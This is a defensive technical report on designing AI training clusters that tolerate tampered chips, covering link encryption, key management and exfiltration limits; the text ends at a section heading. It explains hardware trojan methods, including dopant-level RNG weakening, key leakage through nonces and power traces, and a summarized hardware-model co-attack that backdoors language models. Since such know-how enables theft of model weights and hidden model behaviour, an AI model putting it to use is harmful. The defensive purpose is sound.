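# Designing AI training clusters to limit harm from untrusted accelerator and network chips

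## The chips in a training cluster and what a tampered one could do

An AI training cluster is a large group of computers, in one building or several, that work together to adjust the numbers inside a neural network, called weights, until the network performs its task well. A frontier model has hundreds of billions of weights or more. Accelerators, which are chips such as GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs, do most of the arithmetic. Network cards connect each server to the cluster, and switch chips forward the data. According to *RAPID-LLM* (2025), Meta ran the last stage of pre-training for its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 GPUs. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta network for clusters more than six times that size.

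The operator of such a cluster buys nearly all of these chips and has no practical way to look inside them. Nvidia's Rubin GPU has 336 billion transistors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs), makes it on a 3-nanometer process. Boyle's *NVIDIA DGX SuperPOD Sets the Stage for Rubin-Based Systems* lists five more Nvidia chips that surround the GPU: a CPU, a switch for the links between GPUs, a network card, a data processing unit and an Ethernet switch. All of these chips and their firmware enlarge the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that must behave correctly for its security to hold. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) makes this point and adds that buyers have little leverage because so few vendors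 sell such hardware.

How much harm a tampered chip could do depends first of all on what data passes through it.

### One training step, chip by chip

A training step begins by loading text from storage as tokens, which are words or pieces of words coded as integers. One step typically uses one to ten million tokens. The server's CPU and network card bring them to the accelerator's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which shares a package with the accelerator. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, explains that this memory holds the training data, weights and gradients during training. The accelerator needs the data in plaintext to do arithmetic on it, even if the data is encrypted elsewhere.

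The accelerator then runs the forward pass. It turns each token into a list of numbers and sends these through the model's layers. The intermediate results are called activations. For B sequences of T tokens, with d numbers per token, a layer produces B × T × d values. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that in a small GPT-2-class model, 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens with 768 numbers per token come to about 50 megabytes.

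A frontier model does not fit in one accelerator's memory. The weights of a 100-billion-parameter model alone take about 200 gigabytes, and training needs four to ten times that much. Engineers therefore divide the work among many chips, and how they divide it determines which part each chip handles.

Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside each layer among several accelerators. They must then combine their partial results with an all-reduce, an operation that adds up the accelerators' values and gives each accelerator the total. This happens about four times per layer in every step. In a small example from Avesani and colleagues, the accelerators start an all-reduce every 1.5 milliseconds during the forward pass. Because all-reduces are so frequent, engineers keep this traffic on the scale-up network, the very fast links among accelerators in a rack or pod. In one Rubin rack, 72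 GPUs share such a network, and its switch chips carry an enormous volume of activations.

Pipeline parallelism assigns consecutive layers of the model to each group of accelerators. Each group sends its activations to the next, and during the backward pass the next group sends back the corresponding gradients. A gradient measures how the model's error would change if a given number changed, and the backward pass computes one for every weight. Pipeline traffic can tolerate slower links, so it often travels over the scale-out network, which connects racks and pods.

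In data parallelism, the cluster is divided into replicas, groups of accelerators that together hold one full copy of the model and compute one gradient. The Llama run had eight replicas of 2,048 GPUs. Each replica processed different text and so computed a different gradient. The replicas must add these gradients together before the weights can be updated, and they do so in the big all-reduce that crosses the scale-out network. A gradient has one value per weight, so for 405 billion weights at two bytes per value, it takes up 810 gigabytes, spread over the replica's accelerators.

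A common method is the ring, in which p accelerators form a circle and each cuts its tensor of M bytes into p chunks. The chunks travel around the circle, and each accelerator adds its own values to them, until every accelerator holds one finished chunk. The finished chunks then go around once more so that every accelerator has all of them. Each accelerator sends 2(p − 1)/p × M bytes in total, which approaches 2M as p grows but never reaches it. For security, the main concern is that a false value added anywhere on the ring ends up in every replica's total, and the total doesn't show where it was added.

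On the way, the data passes through several chips. Network cards use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets them read and write any memory the software has opened to them, without the CPU handling each transfer. In the Meta design, a message then passes through a rack switch, a switch for its zone of the building and an aggregation switch. If it is bound for another building, it descends through the same three layers there.

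Once every replica has the summed gradient, each applies the same weight update, so the copies stay identical. Many large runs save memory with fully sharded data parallelism, in which each accelerator keeps only a slice of the weights and collects the rest from its peers shortly before it needs them. The weights themselves then cross the network repeatedly. Even without sharding, someone who had one saved copy of the model and recorded every summed gradient from then on could in principle replay the updates.

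The last operation is saving a checkpoint, which the cluster does regularly but not after every step. Guo and Tomlinson describe hardware failures in these data centers as daily and sometimes hourly events, so the cluster writes its state to storage and restarts from that saved state after a failure. A thief would want a checkpoint because it is what the Foundation for American Innovation calls a portable copy of the model.

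| Chip | Plaintext that passes through it if nobody encrypts the links |
|---|---|
| Accelerator with its HBM | Training data, weights, activations, gradients |
| Scale-up switch | Mostly activations and their gradients |
| Network card and scale-out switch | Training data, pipeline activations, gradients, checkpoint pieces; weights too under full sharding |
| Server CPU | Training data, checkpoint pieces |

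### Trojans, triggers and payloads

A hardware trojan is a hidden, malicious change to a chip's circuitry. Every trojan has a payload, which is the harm it does. Most also have a trigger, the condition that activates them, and the rest are active from the first day. According to *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013), a trojan can enter through a malicious employee or a bought-in circuit block during design, at the factory, or through a swap during assembly and shipping. The factory deserves the most attention here because a change to the masks, the stencils from which a foundry prints its wafers, goes into every chip those masks produce. This is a common-cause compromise, one act that makes many chips fail together.

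A kill switch is the least demanding payload. It only has to stop or cripple the chip at a moment the attacker controls. The attacker doesn't need to send data out or understand the model. A timer can trigger the switch, but the attacker has to set the date at manufacture, perhaps years ahead. A cruder variant, which Becker and colleagues cite from earlier work, makes the circuit age faster, so nobody can predict the exact day it will fail. A signal lets the attacker choose any moment, but it has to reach the chip. For a switch or network card, the signal could be a packet of a certain form, but for an accelerator it would have to be some pattern in the data. Operators routinely recover from one dead server by restarting from a checkpoint. The serious threat is a kill switch that disables thousands of chips, including the spares, within the same hour.

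To exfiltrate data, a tampered chip also needs a route out of the building. An accelerator has no connection of its own to the outside; its output goes to other accelerators, the CPU and the network card. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, lists three routes: the main network, the separate network for managing the machines, and covert channels. It also notes that the terabyte scale of frontier weights makes them hard to move unnoticed. A covert channel of one kilobyte per second would take more than 25 years to send 810 gigabytes.

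But an encryption key has 32 bytes or fewer and would get through the same channel in a fraction of a second. Becker and colleagues built a trojan of this sort in a cipher circuit. It changed the power consumption of just two gates, left the logic as it was, and revealed the secret key to anyone who measured the power in the right way. An attacker who already records the cluster's encrypted traffic outside the cluster needs only the keys, because the operator's own links have already carried the data out.

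Result corruption means that the chip returns wrong numbers. Accelerators sometimes do this by accident, which operators call silent data corruption. *A witch-hunt for trojans in our chips*, an article by security researchers on the blog Bentham's Gaze, argues that anyone able to build a trojan could make it look like an accidental defect. But an attacker would find it hard to produce a useful error. Random noise in the gradients may slow or spoil a training run, and the operators will probably notice. To plant a hidden behavior in the model, the trojan would have to change particular numbers in a particular direction, while the arithmetic units handle streams of values that aren't labeled with the layer or word they belong to. The foundry also has to finalize the circuit before anyone has settled the architecture of the model that will run on it.

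Two research demonstrations split the attack between the chip and the model. In *HAMLOCK* (2025), a model that looks clean misbehaves only when it runs on a compromised accelerator. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026) extends the idea to language models. A trojan that steered the model on its own would need too much circuitry to store the data for each behavior. Instead, the trojan injects one small signal, once, into a model whose weights were edited beforehand to turn that signal into harmful output. The attack had a high success rate on three models and three kinds of harmful output, and the models otherwise performed almost normally. Neither demonstration corrupts a training run, however. Both concern edge accelerators, the small chips in devices that run finished models, and both require a model prepared to work with the trojan.

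In an older design, summarized by Becker and colleagues, King and colleagues put a trojan in a processor so that one special network packet would give an outsider complete control. This general-purpose back door solves the foresight problem differently, by letting the attacker decide years later what to do with it. The attacker still has to get the packet into the cluster, and blocking outside traffic is a serious obstacle to that.

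### Why inspection cannot clear a chip

Functional testing on delivery is a poor way to find trojans. Factories already run functional tests, in which they feed inputs to a chip and compare the outputs with the correct ones. These tests find defects well, but test engineers derive them from the intended design, so they have no reason to exercise gates that the design does not contain. If a trojan's trigger is one particular 64-bit value, trying every possible value at a billion per second would take more than 580 years.

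Another approach is to measure the chip's power draw, timing or electromagnetic emissions and compare them with those of a "golden chip" known to be clean. According to Becker and colleagues, this method can detect trojans down to about 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the whole design. If the same limit held for a Rubin GPU, a trojan of 30 million transistors could escape detection. If the foundry altered the masks, every chip made from them has the same flaw, so none of them can serve as the golden chip.

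The remaining option is to inspect the chip under a microscope. A laboratory opens the package, strips the chip layer by layer, photographs each layer and compares the pictures with the design. This destroys the chip, so it only works on samples. Sampling can still find tampering that affects every chip of a type, because the sampled chips have it too, but the tampering is hard to recognize.

Becker and colleagues showed that a chip can be altered without changing the appearance of its metal and polysilicon layers, which inspectors photograph. Chipmakers give silicon its electrical properties by implanting small amounts of other elements, called dopants, of two opposite kinds. The researchers swapped one kind for the other in a few transistors and left every wire in place. An inverter, for example, is a gate that turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. One of its transistors can connect the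 output to the supply voltage, and another can connect it to ground. With the wrong dopants, the first connects permanently and the second never conducts, so the gate always outputs 1.

They then applied this to a circuit derived from the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. That generator produces each 128-bit number r by encrypting a value c under a key K, so r = AES_K(c), where both c and K are unpredictable. The trojan fixes K and all but n bits of c at constant values. The output still looks random to an outsider because the encryption scrambles it, but somebody who knows the constants has only 2ⁿ possibilities to try instead of 2¹²⁸. With n = 32, that is about four billion, which a computer can easily search, so a secret key made with such numbers would give no protection against that person. The output still passed NIST's statistical tests for randomness and the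 generator's built-in self-test, which compares a checksum with a stored reference.

According to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015), advanced imaging could reveal dopant changes, but doing so is extremely difficult for large designs on modern processes. High-quality images of a chip's contact layer already cost 16 times as much as images of a metal layer. A more recent proposal is to image a chip's logic states with a laser.

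Simpler alterations are usually easier to find. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports a 2023 experiment in which researchers compared electron-microscope images of four chips against design files that had been altered. They found 37 of the 40 alterations, with about 500 false alarms among 1.5 million cells, the standard building blocks of logic. All three misses were on the chip with the smallest structures, 28 nanometers, and the team hoped that better images would help. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reexamined the same images and found that much of the difficulty arises because some cells with opposite functions look alike from the back of the chip. The 28-nanometer library had five pairs that their method could not tell apart. By exchanging only two cells, they altered the layout of a small processor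 so that it would treat all software as having the highest privileges.

Dorschel and colleagues recommend that chip designers avoid the look-alike pairs, which they can do with little overhead. But this only helps against an attacker who does nothing except swap cells. They write that "no practical defenses are feasible" against a foundry that can alter the chip however it likes. It is uncertain how the results carry over to a 3-nanometer GPU. The 40-, 65- and 90-nanometer libraries had almost the same average similarity between cells, so the evidence that smaller is worse comes from the 28-nanometer chip alone. Still, nothing in the evidence suggests that a chip with 336 billion transistors would be easier to check for tampering.

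### What the public record contains

There is no public case of a foundry tampering with an AI chip. In 2013, Becker and colleagues knew of no real hardware trojan in any chip. Around 2017, Bentham's Gaze reported that nobody had detected malicious circuitry in a military or commercial chip, and that the known incidents were traced to firmware and were mostly honest mistakes. The best-known story, of a kill switch in a Syrian air-defense radar, is a rumor. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) lists model corruption, backdoors and data theft as possible effects of a trojan in a GPU or TPU, but gives no actual case. The NIST draft of July 2026 warns that states target accelerators and networking gear, but its examples of supply-chain attacks involve software.

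The absence of reported tampering is weak evidence that the chips are clean, because the tools for detecting it are poor. It is somewhat better evidence that attackers have had easier options, especially firmware. Becker and colleagues thought the main difficulty in practice would be understanding the victim's design and test procedure. A foundry receives a chip's design as geometric shapes, so someone there would have to work out which few of its billions of transistors are worth changing. A patient state with access to the design files could probably do this, but whether any has tried is unknown.

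### Four cases

We can judge a defense only after specifying which chips we assume are hostile, meaning that they carry a trojan an adversary controls. The four cases below are ordered from mildest to worst.

| Case | Hostile chips | Chips that still behave |
|---|---|---|
| A | Switch chips, in the scale-up and scale-out networks | Network cards, accelerators, CPUs |
| B | Switch chips and network cards | Accelerators, CPUs |
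| C | All accelerators of one type | Switches, network cards, CPUs, accelerators of other types |
| D | Several chip types from one foundry, through a common-cause compromise | Only chips made elsewhere |

In case A, the adversary can copy, alter, delay or drop anything that crosses the network, but can't access the memory at either end. In case B, the adversary can also access that memory through RDMA. There is also a hostile chip at the point where traffic leaves the server, so any protection that starts in the network card starts too late to protect the traffic from that chip.

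In Case C, the tampered accelerators have all the plaintext, and they also have the keys if they encrypt their own traffic. However, everything they send has to pass through chips that still work correctly, and these can count, limit or block it. The operator can no longer rely on one accelerator to check another of the same type, because both may return the same wrong result.

In case D, the chips around a hostile chip can't be trusted either. A hostile accelerator can hide data in its traffic, a hostile network card can let that traffic through, and a security chip from the same foundry may report that both are trustworthy. How likely this is depends partly on how many of the cluster's chips come from one manufacturer, and few manufacturers make leading-edge chips. A defense that works in cases A to C may give no protection in case D unless at least a small part of it runs on a chip from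 a different foundry.

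## Encrypting links so that switches and network cards see only ciphertext

An operator can make a tampered switch much less useful to an attacker by encrypting data before it reaches the switch. The switch can still forward packets because it needs only their addresses, but the tokens, activations and gradients inside are ciphertext, which looks random to anyone without the key. The protection depends on which chip encrypts the data and which chips hold the key.

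### What authenticated encryption does to a packet

Most of the schemes below use AES-GCM, a form of authenticated encryption, which hides data and also lets the receiver detect changes to it. The sender and receiver share a secret key K, usually of 256 bits. Each packet then goes through these steps:

1. The sender chooses a nonce N, a number that it must never use again with the same key. Usually this is a packet counter.
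2. It runs the AES cipher on N together with a block number, under K. This gives 16 random-looking bytes per block, which the sender combines with the data by XOR, a bitwise addition without carrying. For block i, the ciphertext is Cᵢ = Pᵢ ⊕ AES_K(N, i), where Pᵢ is the plaintext.
3. It uses K and N to compute a 16-byte tag from the ciphertext and from any headers that must stay readable.
4. The receiver computes the tag again and discards the packet if the two tags differ. Otherwise it decrypts the packet by repeating the XOR.

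A switch that alters one bit of a gradient would have to guess the new tag, with about a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of success. These protections fail if a nonce repeats under the same key. Both packets are then encrypted with the same keystream, so the XOR of the ciphertexts equals the XOR of the plaintexts (C ⊕ C′ = P ⊕ P′), and anyone who has both ciphertexts and knows one plaintext can recover the other. Repeated nonces also help an attacker forge tags.

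The tag doesn't stop a hostile switch from storing a valid gradient packet and replaying it later, so receivers have to reject sequence numbers they have already accepted. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025) describes how this works in Ultra Ethernet, an industry standard for AI networks. An encrypted connection must close and reopen after two billion packets, before its sequence numbers can repeat. On an 800-gigabit link carrying 4,096-byte packets at full speed, that takes about 82 seconds. If the receiver accepted any starting number when the connection reopened, it would also accept old packets. It can prevent this by issuing a random starting number, which adds one round trip, or by storing the last number of the previous connection and rejecting anything lower, which usually avoids the extra trip.

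### Where the encryption ends

MACsec, a security standard for Ethernet, encrypts the link between two neighboring ports. The switch at the end of the cable decrypts each packet, looks up where to send it, and encrypts it again for the next cable. MACsec can also serve a group of devices. *MKA optimization for group CAs* (Seaman, 2025) describes how an elected key server distributes the data keys to the group's members. Usually, though, every switch on the path is an endpoint and holds keys, so MACsec protects against someone who taps a fiber but not against a hostile switch.

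The next option is to encrypt in the sending server's network card and decrypt in the receiving server's. IPsec, a long-established internet standard, can do this, and so can Google's PSP and the security sublayer of Ultra Ethernet. Switches then handle only ciphertext, which protects the scale-out network in case A. This doesn't protect the scale-up network, whose traffic never passes through a network card. It also fails in case B, because the network card receives plaintext and holds the keys. Operators should check that encryption is switched on, because *Ultra Ethernet’s Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* calls the security service optional, although heise online's *Ultra Ethernet is ready* describes encryption as standard on every connection. Some clusters also don't use Ultra Ethernet. The reference design by Guo and Tomlinson, for example, joins the racks with an InfiniBand-type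 network.

To address case B, the accelerator itself has to encrypt. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes two ways to get data into an accelerator that supports encryption, such as Nvidia's H100. In one, only the accelerator has the key, and the CPU passes along data it can't read. In the other, the CPU decrypts the data in an isolated area of its memory and encrypts it again for the accelerator, so the CPU becomes part of the trusted computing base. The paper is about finished models and doesn't cover the links between accelerators. Nvidia added encryption for NVLink, its scale-up link, in Blackwell, the generation after the H100.

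Encrypting a link inside the server is not enough to address case B. PCIe, the standard connection between chips in a server, has its own encryption, but if the link runs from an accelerator to a network card, the card decrypts the data on arrival. The same problem arises on NVLink if the switch chip holds keys. The sending accelerator has to encrypt the data so that only the receiving accelerator can decrypt it. It also has to restrict what the network card can reach through RDMA, because a card that can read the memory holding plaintext gradients can get them without breaking the encryption. The receiving accelerator should copy each packet to memory the card can't write to before checking the authentication tag, or the card could swap the contents after the check.

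An operator can also put a separate encryptor (a chip or a box) on the cable between the network card and the first switch. The card still has the plaintext, but the encryptor encrypts everything the card sends, so a hostile card can't simply pass readable data to a hostile switch. An encryptor is much simpler than an accelerator or a switch, and an older factory could make it. In case D, it could be the only trustworthy chip on the path. Placing it between the accelerator and the network card would also protect against the card, but this is harder to build because the encryptor would have to hide the data while leaving the card's RDMA commands readable.

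| Where encryption ends | Chips that handle plaintext | Cases it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Every hop (MACsec) | Switches, network cards, accelerators, CPUs | None; it protects cables |
| Network card (IPsec, PSP, Ultra Ethernet) | Network cards, accelerators, CPUs | A, on the scale-out network |
| Encryptor between card and switch | Encryptors, network cards, accelerators, CPUs | A, on the scale-out network; also hostile switches in D, if the encryptor is from an unaffected foundry |
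| Accelerator to accelerator | Accelerators, sometimes CPUs | A and B |

### Keys for 100,000 endpoints

If every pair of endpoints has its own key, n endpoints need n(n − 1)/2 keys. For 100,000 endpoints, that is 4,999,950,000 keys, of which each endpoint holds 99,999. The keys alone would take up only 3.2 megabytes per endpoint, but encryption hardware stores more than the key. *Announcing PSP's cryptographic hardware offload at scale is now open source* (Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh, 2022) assumes 256 bytes for each connection in each direction. At that size, connections to 99,999 peers take up 51 megabytes on every network card. Google's servers were a harder case because each connection needed its own key, and ten million connections would have taken 5 gigabytes. A training cluster often needs far fewer keys, since an accelerator in a ring sends only to its neighbor. Still, the IETF's *EESP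 Stateless Encryption* (2026), a draft internet standard, includes large computing clusters among the settings it addresses.

PSP avoids the receiver's table by computing keys when they are needed. To open a connection, the receiving card derives a connection key from its secret device key and an index number, and software passes the connection key to the sender. Every packet carries the index number in its header, so the receiving card can derive the same key again instead of storing it. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *PSP Security Protocol*, the card makes a new device key with its own random number generator, usually every day, and nobody can read that key out of the card.

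That last rule protects against a dishonest administrator, but it also prevents anyone from checking the key. If a foundry had put the dopant trojan of Becker and colleagues into the card's random number generator, the device key might be one of only four billion possible keys. Someone who recorded the traffic could then work out the key and decrypt everything sent to that card, even though the card transmitted nothing unusual. An operator worried about this should prefer a design that generates keys outside the card, or at least one that mixes in randomness from a generator made elsewhere.

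Ultra Ethernet takes its keys from an outside management server, which gives all members of a "secure domain" the same key and replaces it when membership changes. If the whole cluster is one domain, 100,000 endpoints need only one key. But each member then has to trust all the others, as heise online points out. Any card in the domain can read every packet it gets hold of and forge packets in any other member's name, so a leaked key exposes the entire network.

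A group key can also safely encrypt only a limited number of packets. *Ultra Ethernet’s Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* puts the limit between 2²⁷ and 2³⁴·⁵ packets per key, depending on the assumptions about the attacker. One 800-gigabit card sends about 24 million packets of 4,096 bytes per second. If 100,000 such cards used the same key directly at full speed, they would reach even the higher limit in 10 milliseconds. The standard therefore lets each card derive its own sending key from the group key and its address. A sending key then lasts between 5.5 seconds and 17 minutes, and the standard allows it to be renewed automatically as the packet counter rises. Separate sending keys don't limit the damage if the group key leaks, because anybody who has it can derive all the others.

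Smaller domains limit the damage from a leaked key. Suppose a cluster has eight replicas of 2,048 accelerators, and each accelerator in a replica holds a different slice of the model. When the replicas add up their gradients, an accelerator exchanges data only with the seven that hold the same slice in the other replicas. If the operator gives each set of eight its own domain, one leaked key exposes 1/2,048 of the gradient. Pipeline traffic needs additional domains, but these are also small.

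These measures help if only a few network cards are compromised. If one foundry has tampered with every card of a type, both cards that hold each pair key are compromised, so using five billion keys gives no more protection than using one.

### What a hostile switch can still do

A switch that can't read or alter data can still drop, delay or reorder packets. Dropped packets slow communication because the sender has to transmit them again. Delays can be as harmful as losses, since an all-reduce finishes only when the slowest participant does. Reordering matters less on networks designed for it, such as Ultra Ethernet, where packets may take different paths and arrive in any order, and the receiver sorts them by sequence number.

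A subtler attack uses the signals switches send to report congestion. Ultra Ethernet treats switches as untrusted, but they must be able to mark a packet when their queues fill up, or cut off its contents and forward only the header so that the receiver quickly requests a new copy. The tag can't cover these changes, so a hostile switch can make them at any time. A sender that gets back a congestion mark along with a long round-trip time sharply reduces the amount of data it has in flight. A switch that marks packets and holds them briefly could thus make honest senders slow down, and the operators would have trouble telling this from an overloaded network.

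Connection setup can also create vulnerabilities. When a Linux server upgrades an ordinary connection to PSP, the sequence numbers sent before the upgrade are unprotected. According to the Linux kernel documentation, someone on the path could shift them to delete the beginning of the encrypted stream. The software can prevent this by sending an explicit message that marks where the protected data starts.

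Traffic through the switch also reveals which devices communicate, when, and how much data they send. The total volume of an all-reduce gives a good estimate of the number of weights. The gap between bursts gives the duration of a training step, and large regular flows to storage are probably checkpoints. An operator could hide these patterns by sending dummy traffic at a constant rate, but the network is often the bottleneck, and the dummy traffic would use a lot of its bandwidth to protect facts that are much less valuable than the weights.

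### Switches that add up gradients

Some switches can do part of an all-reduce. Each accelerator sends its M bytes once, the switch adds the values, and every accelerator receives the total. This nearly halves the traffic compared with a ring, in which each accelerator sends almost 2M bytes. But the switch has to read the gradients to add them, and adding two AES-GCM ciphertexts gives a meaningless result. An operator in case A therefore has to give up either this speedup or ordinary encryption.

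Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data that remains encrypted, avoids the choice. *HEAR* (2023), by Chrapek, Khalilov and Hoefler, uses this method. For whole numbers, each accelerator adds a secret mask to its value so that the switch handles only random-looking numbers. All arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit. Suppose the limit is 100, three accelerators have the values 5, 7 and 1, and their masks are 40, 85 and 62. They send 45, 92 and 63. The switch adds these to get 200, which wraps to 0. The masks add up to 187, which wraps to 87. The accelerators can compute the masks from shared keys, so they subtract 87 from 0 and get −87, which wraps to 13, the correct total.

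The masks must be new for every value and every step, so the accelerators have to generate about as many random-looking bytes as they would for AES-GCM. In a large group, it would be slow for each accelerator to compute everyone else's masks as well, but the accelerators can choose masks that mostly cancel out. *HEAR* supports both integers and floating-point numbers, which gradients usually consist of. It needs no new hardware and reports minimal overhead in high-performance computing programs. General homomorphic encryption performs much worse, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that it was not yet usable for running large models. *HEAR* can do better because an all-reduce needs only addition, which is comparatively easy to do on encrypted values.

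Masking keeps a training run secret from a hostile switch, but without an added check, the operator loses protection against tampering. If the switch in the example adds 3 to its result, the accelerators get 16 instead of 13 and have no tag with which to detect the change. They could also send each value multiplied by a secret factor, again masked, and check that the two totals have the right ratio. However, this doubles the traffic, which cancels the saving from using the switch. One check number for a whole block of values would add less traffic.

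### Throughput and latency

The best public figure for the overhead of encryption comes from Google's production servers. Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh report that encrypting in software took about 0.7 percent of the company's processing power, plus memory, and that moving the work to network cards with PSP saved 0.5 percent. These are 2022 averages across a huge fleet running ordinary services. The percentages don't apply to a training cluster, which sends far more data per server.

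Few independent measurements of encryption speed exist for hardware from 2025 and 2026, and most available figures are vendors' specifications. Rambus sells circuit designs that encrypt Ultra Ethernet traffic at up to 1.6 terabits per second, twice the speed of an 800-gigabit network card. Nvidia advertises nearly the same throughput on Blackwell with encryption as without it. Both claims are plausible because AES is easy to build into hardware, but neither comes from comparing a large training run with and without encryption.

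In Ultra Ethernet, the tag takes 16 bytes and the packet counter with its key period takes 8. These 24 bytes add an overhead of 0.6 percent to a 4,096-byte packet and 9 percent to a 256-byte packet. Gradients travel in large packets, so the overhead for most training traffic should be closer to 0.6 percent.

The added delay is also modest if the hardware keeps up with the link. The receiver can't release a packet until it has received the last byte and verified the authentication tag, and a 4,096-byte packet takes 41 nanoseconds to arrive at 800 gigabits per second. If encryption and decryption together add 100 nanoseconds per transfer, each all-reduce in a ring of eight accelerators takes 1.4 microseconds longer, because it requires 14 transfers in sequence. In the small example from Avesani and colleagues, all-reduces were 1.5 milliseconds apart, so the slowdown would be about 0.1 percent.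 In a ring of 1,000 accelerators, each all-reduce would take 0.2 milliseconds longer, which matters little for a large gradient but could matter for frequent small messages.

If software encryption runs at 5 gigabytes per second on each CPU core, an 800-gigabit link running at full speed needs 20 cores to encrypt outgoing traffic and another 20 to decrypt incoming traffic. Scale-up links are many times faster. An operator whose accelerators lack built-in link encryption therefore can't realistically add it later in software, and has to decide whether to get it when buying the chips.

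### Two encryptors from different suppliers

An encryptor is also a chip that somebody might have tampered with. The US National Security Agency (NSA) deals with this risk through a requirement known as the Rule of Two. Under its Commercial Solutions for Classified program, agencies may use commercial products to send classified data over untrusted networks if they encrypt it twice, with two independent products that normally come from different manufacturers.

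In a cluster, the inner encryptor would sit closer to the accelerator and the outer one closer to the switch, each with its own keys. A hostile outer encryptor would handle only ciphertext from the inner one, and although a hostile inner encryptor might hide its key in its nonces, the outer one would encrypt those too. An attacker would therefore have to compromise both to read the data. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of being compromised, the chance of both being compromised would be 1 in 10,000.

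Independence is hard to establish because two brands of encryptor may contain chips from the same foundry, or may rely on the same bought-in AES circuit or random number generator. In case D, two such products count as one. An operator who applies the rule to hostile foundries has to find out who made each chip, because the encryptor manufacturer's name doesn't identify the foundry.

Designers can also easily count layers that don't help. MACsec plus PSP is only one layer of protection in case A, because a hostile switch removes the MACsec layer itself. Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI* recommends combining MACsec, IPsec and Ultra Ethernet security because each has a different role, and Broadcom (2026) lists MACsec next to PSP among the options for both scale-up and scale-out Ethernet. Encryption in the accelerator plus PSP in the network card makes two layers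 against a switch and one against a card. If the same company supplies the accelerator and the card, as Nvidia often does, the pair still doesn't satisfy the Rule of Two.

### Key exchange after the December 2026 announcement

Two chips need a shared key before they can use AES-GCM. They commonly agree on one with public-key cryptography, which works over a line that others can read and requires no earlier shared secret. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly stated on December 5, 2026, that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers and rest on different mathematics. Both companies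 plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, and critical systems sooner.

A cluster designer can't tell from the statement which algorithm to distrust. The recommended remedy suggests the problem is in public-key methods, because the post-quantum standards replace those used for key exchange and signatures and leave AES in place. A designer could reasonably keep AES-256 for the packets and change how the chips obtain their keys. The danger is greatest for traffic that an outsider can record, such as traffic between two buildings. Somebody who stored both the key exchange and the encrypted gradients could break the key exchange years later and then decrypt the gradients. The NSA (2026) warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose, and on December 2 it urged operators of national security systems to speed up their post-quantum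 transition.

Post-quantum key exchange adds almost no traffic to a cluster. With ML-KEM, the NIST standard for this task, each side sends 1,568 bytes at the highest security level. If 100,000 endpoints each run one exchange with a key server, the exchanges total 314 megabytes, compared with 810 gigabytes for a single copy of the gradient in the Llama example. The packets themselves don't change. PSP is convenient here because it has no key exchange of its own, so software can use any key exchange with it.

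The designer can keep the older method by using a hybrid exchange, which runs it alongside ML-KEM and derives the key from both results, so an attacker has to break both. This caution has some basis because cryptographers have had less time to test newer schemes. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and a better attack on versions of AES with fewer rounds than the real cipher. Neither finding affects systems in use, and HAWK is a different scheme from ML-KEM. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that readiness now depends more on being able to change algorithms than on trusting any one of them.

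Unlike the internet, a cluster can have a single owner, whose staff can also load a secret symmetric key into each device at installation and derive later keys from it. This avoids public-key exchange and the uncertainty about public-key methods, but anyone who copied an installation key could decrypt both previously recorded and new traffic.

The parts inside the chips are the hardest to change. The NSA singles out firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust (the circuits that check what code a device runs) because owners may be unable to update their algorithms after purchase. An operator who buys 100,000 network cards with an outdated built-in signature check may have to replace them, even if their link encryption is up to date.

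### When the accelerator holds the keys

Of the possible arrangements, encryption between accelerators protects best against hostile switches and network cards but worst against a hostile accelerator. In case C, the accelerator has both the keys and the plaintext. If it can choose its own 12-byte nonces, it could leak a 32-byte key to anyone recording the traffic, using three packets that look normal.

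The operator can keep the keys out of the accelerator by encrypting in the network card or a separate encryptor. A hostile accelerator would then have to leak the data itself, which is far larger than the keys. Encrypting inside the accelerator therefore makes sense only if the operator distrusts the network card more. An encryptor placed between the two and made by a different foundry would address both concerns, if someone built one fast enough for the link.

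Under any arrangement, the accelerator has access to the plaintext, because it can't multiply numbers it can't read. Encrypting data inside the accelerator can even prevent uncompromised chips from inspecting traffic. The Foundation for American Innovation observes that accelerator networks already lack points where an operator could inspect traffic and enforce rules, and a network card that carries only ciphertext can't inspect the contents. The card can still count the bytes, check their destination and refuse to send them.

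## Limiting what a malicious chip can send out of the data center

A hostile accelerator can read the weights in plaintext, but a thief gains nothing until the data reaches someone outside. Containment therefore restricts the routes by which the chip could send data out of the building. RAND (2024), a report on protecting model weights from an American research organization, uses this approach and sorts defenses into five security levels. At Level 5, the highest, RAND expects training to run on a completely isolated network. Several people must approve anything that leaves it, including disks and paper, and no more than 50 GB may leave per month in total.

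### A cap on outgoing data

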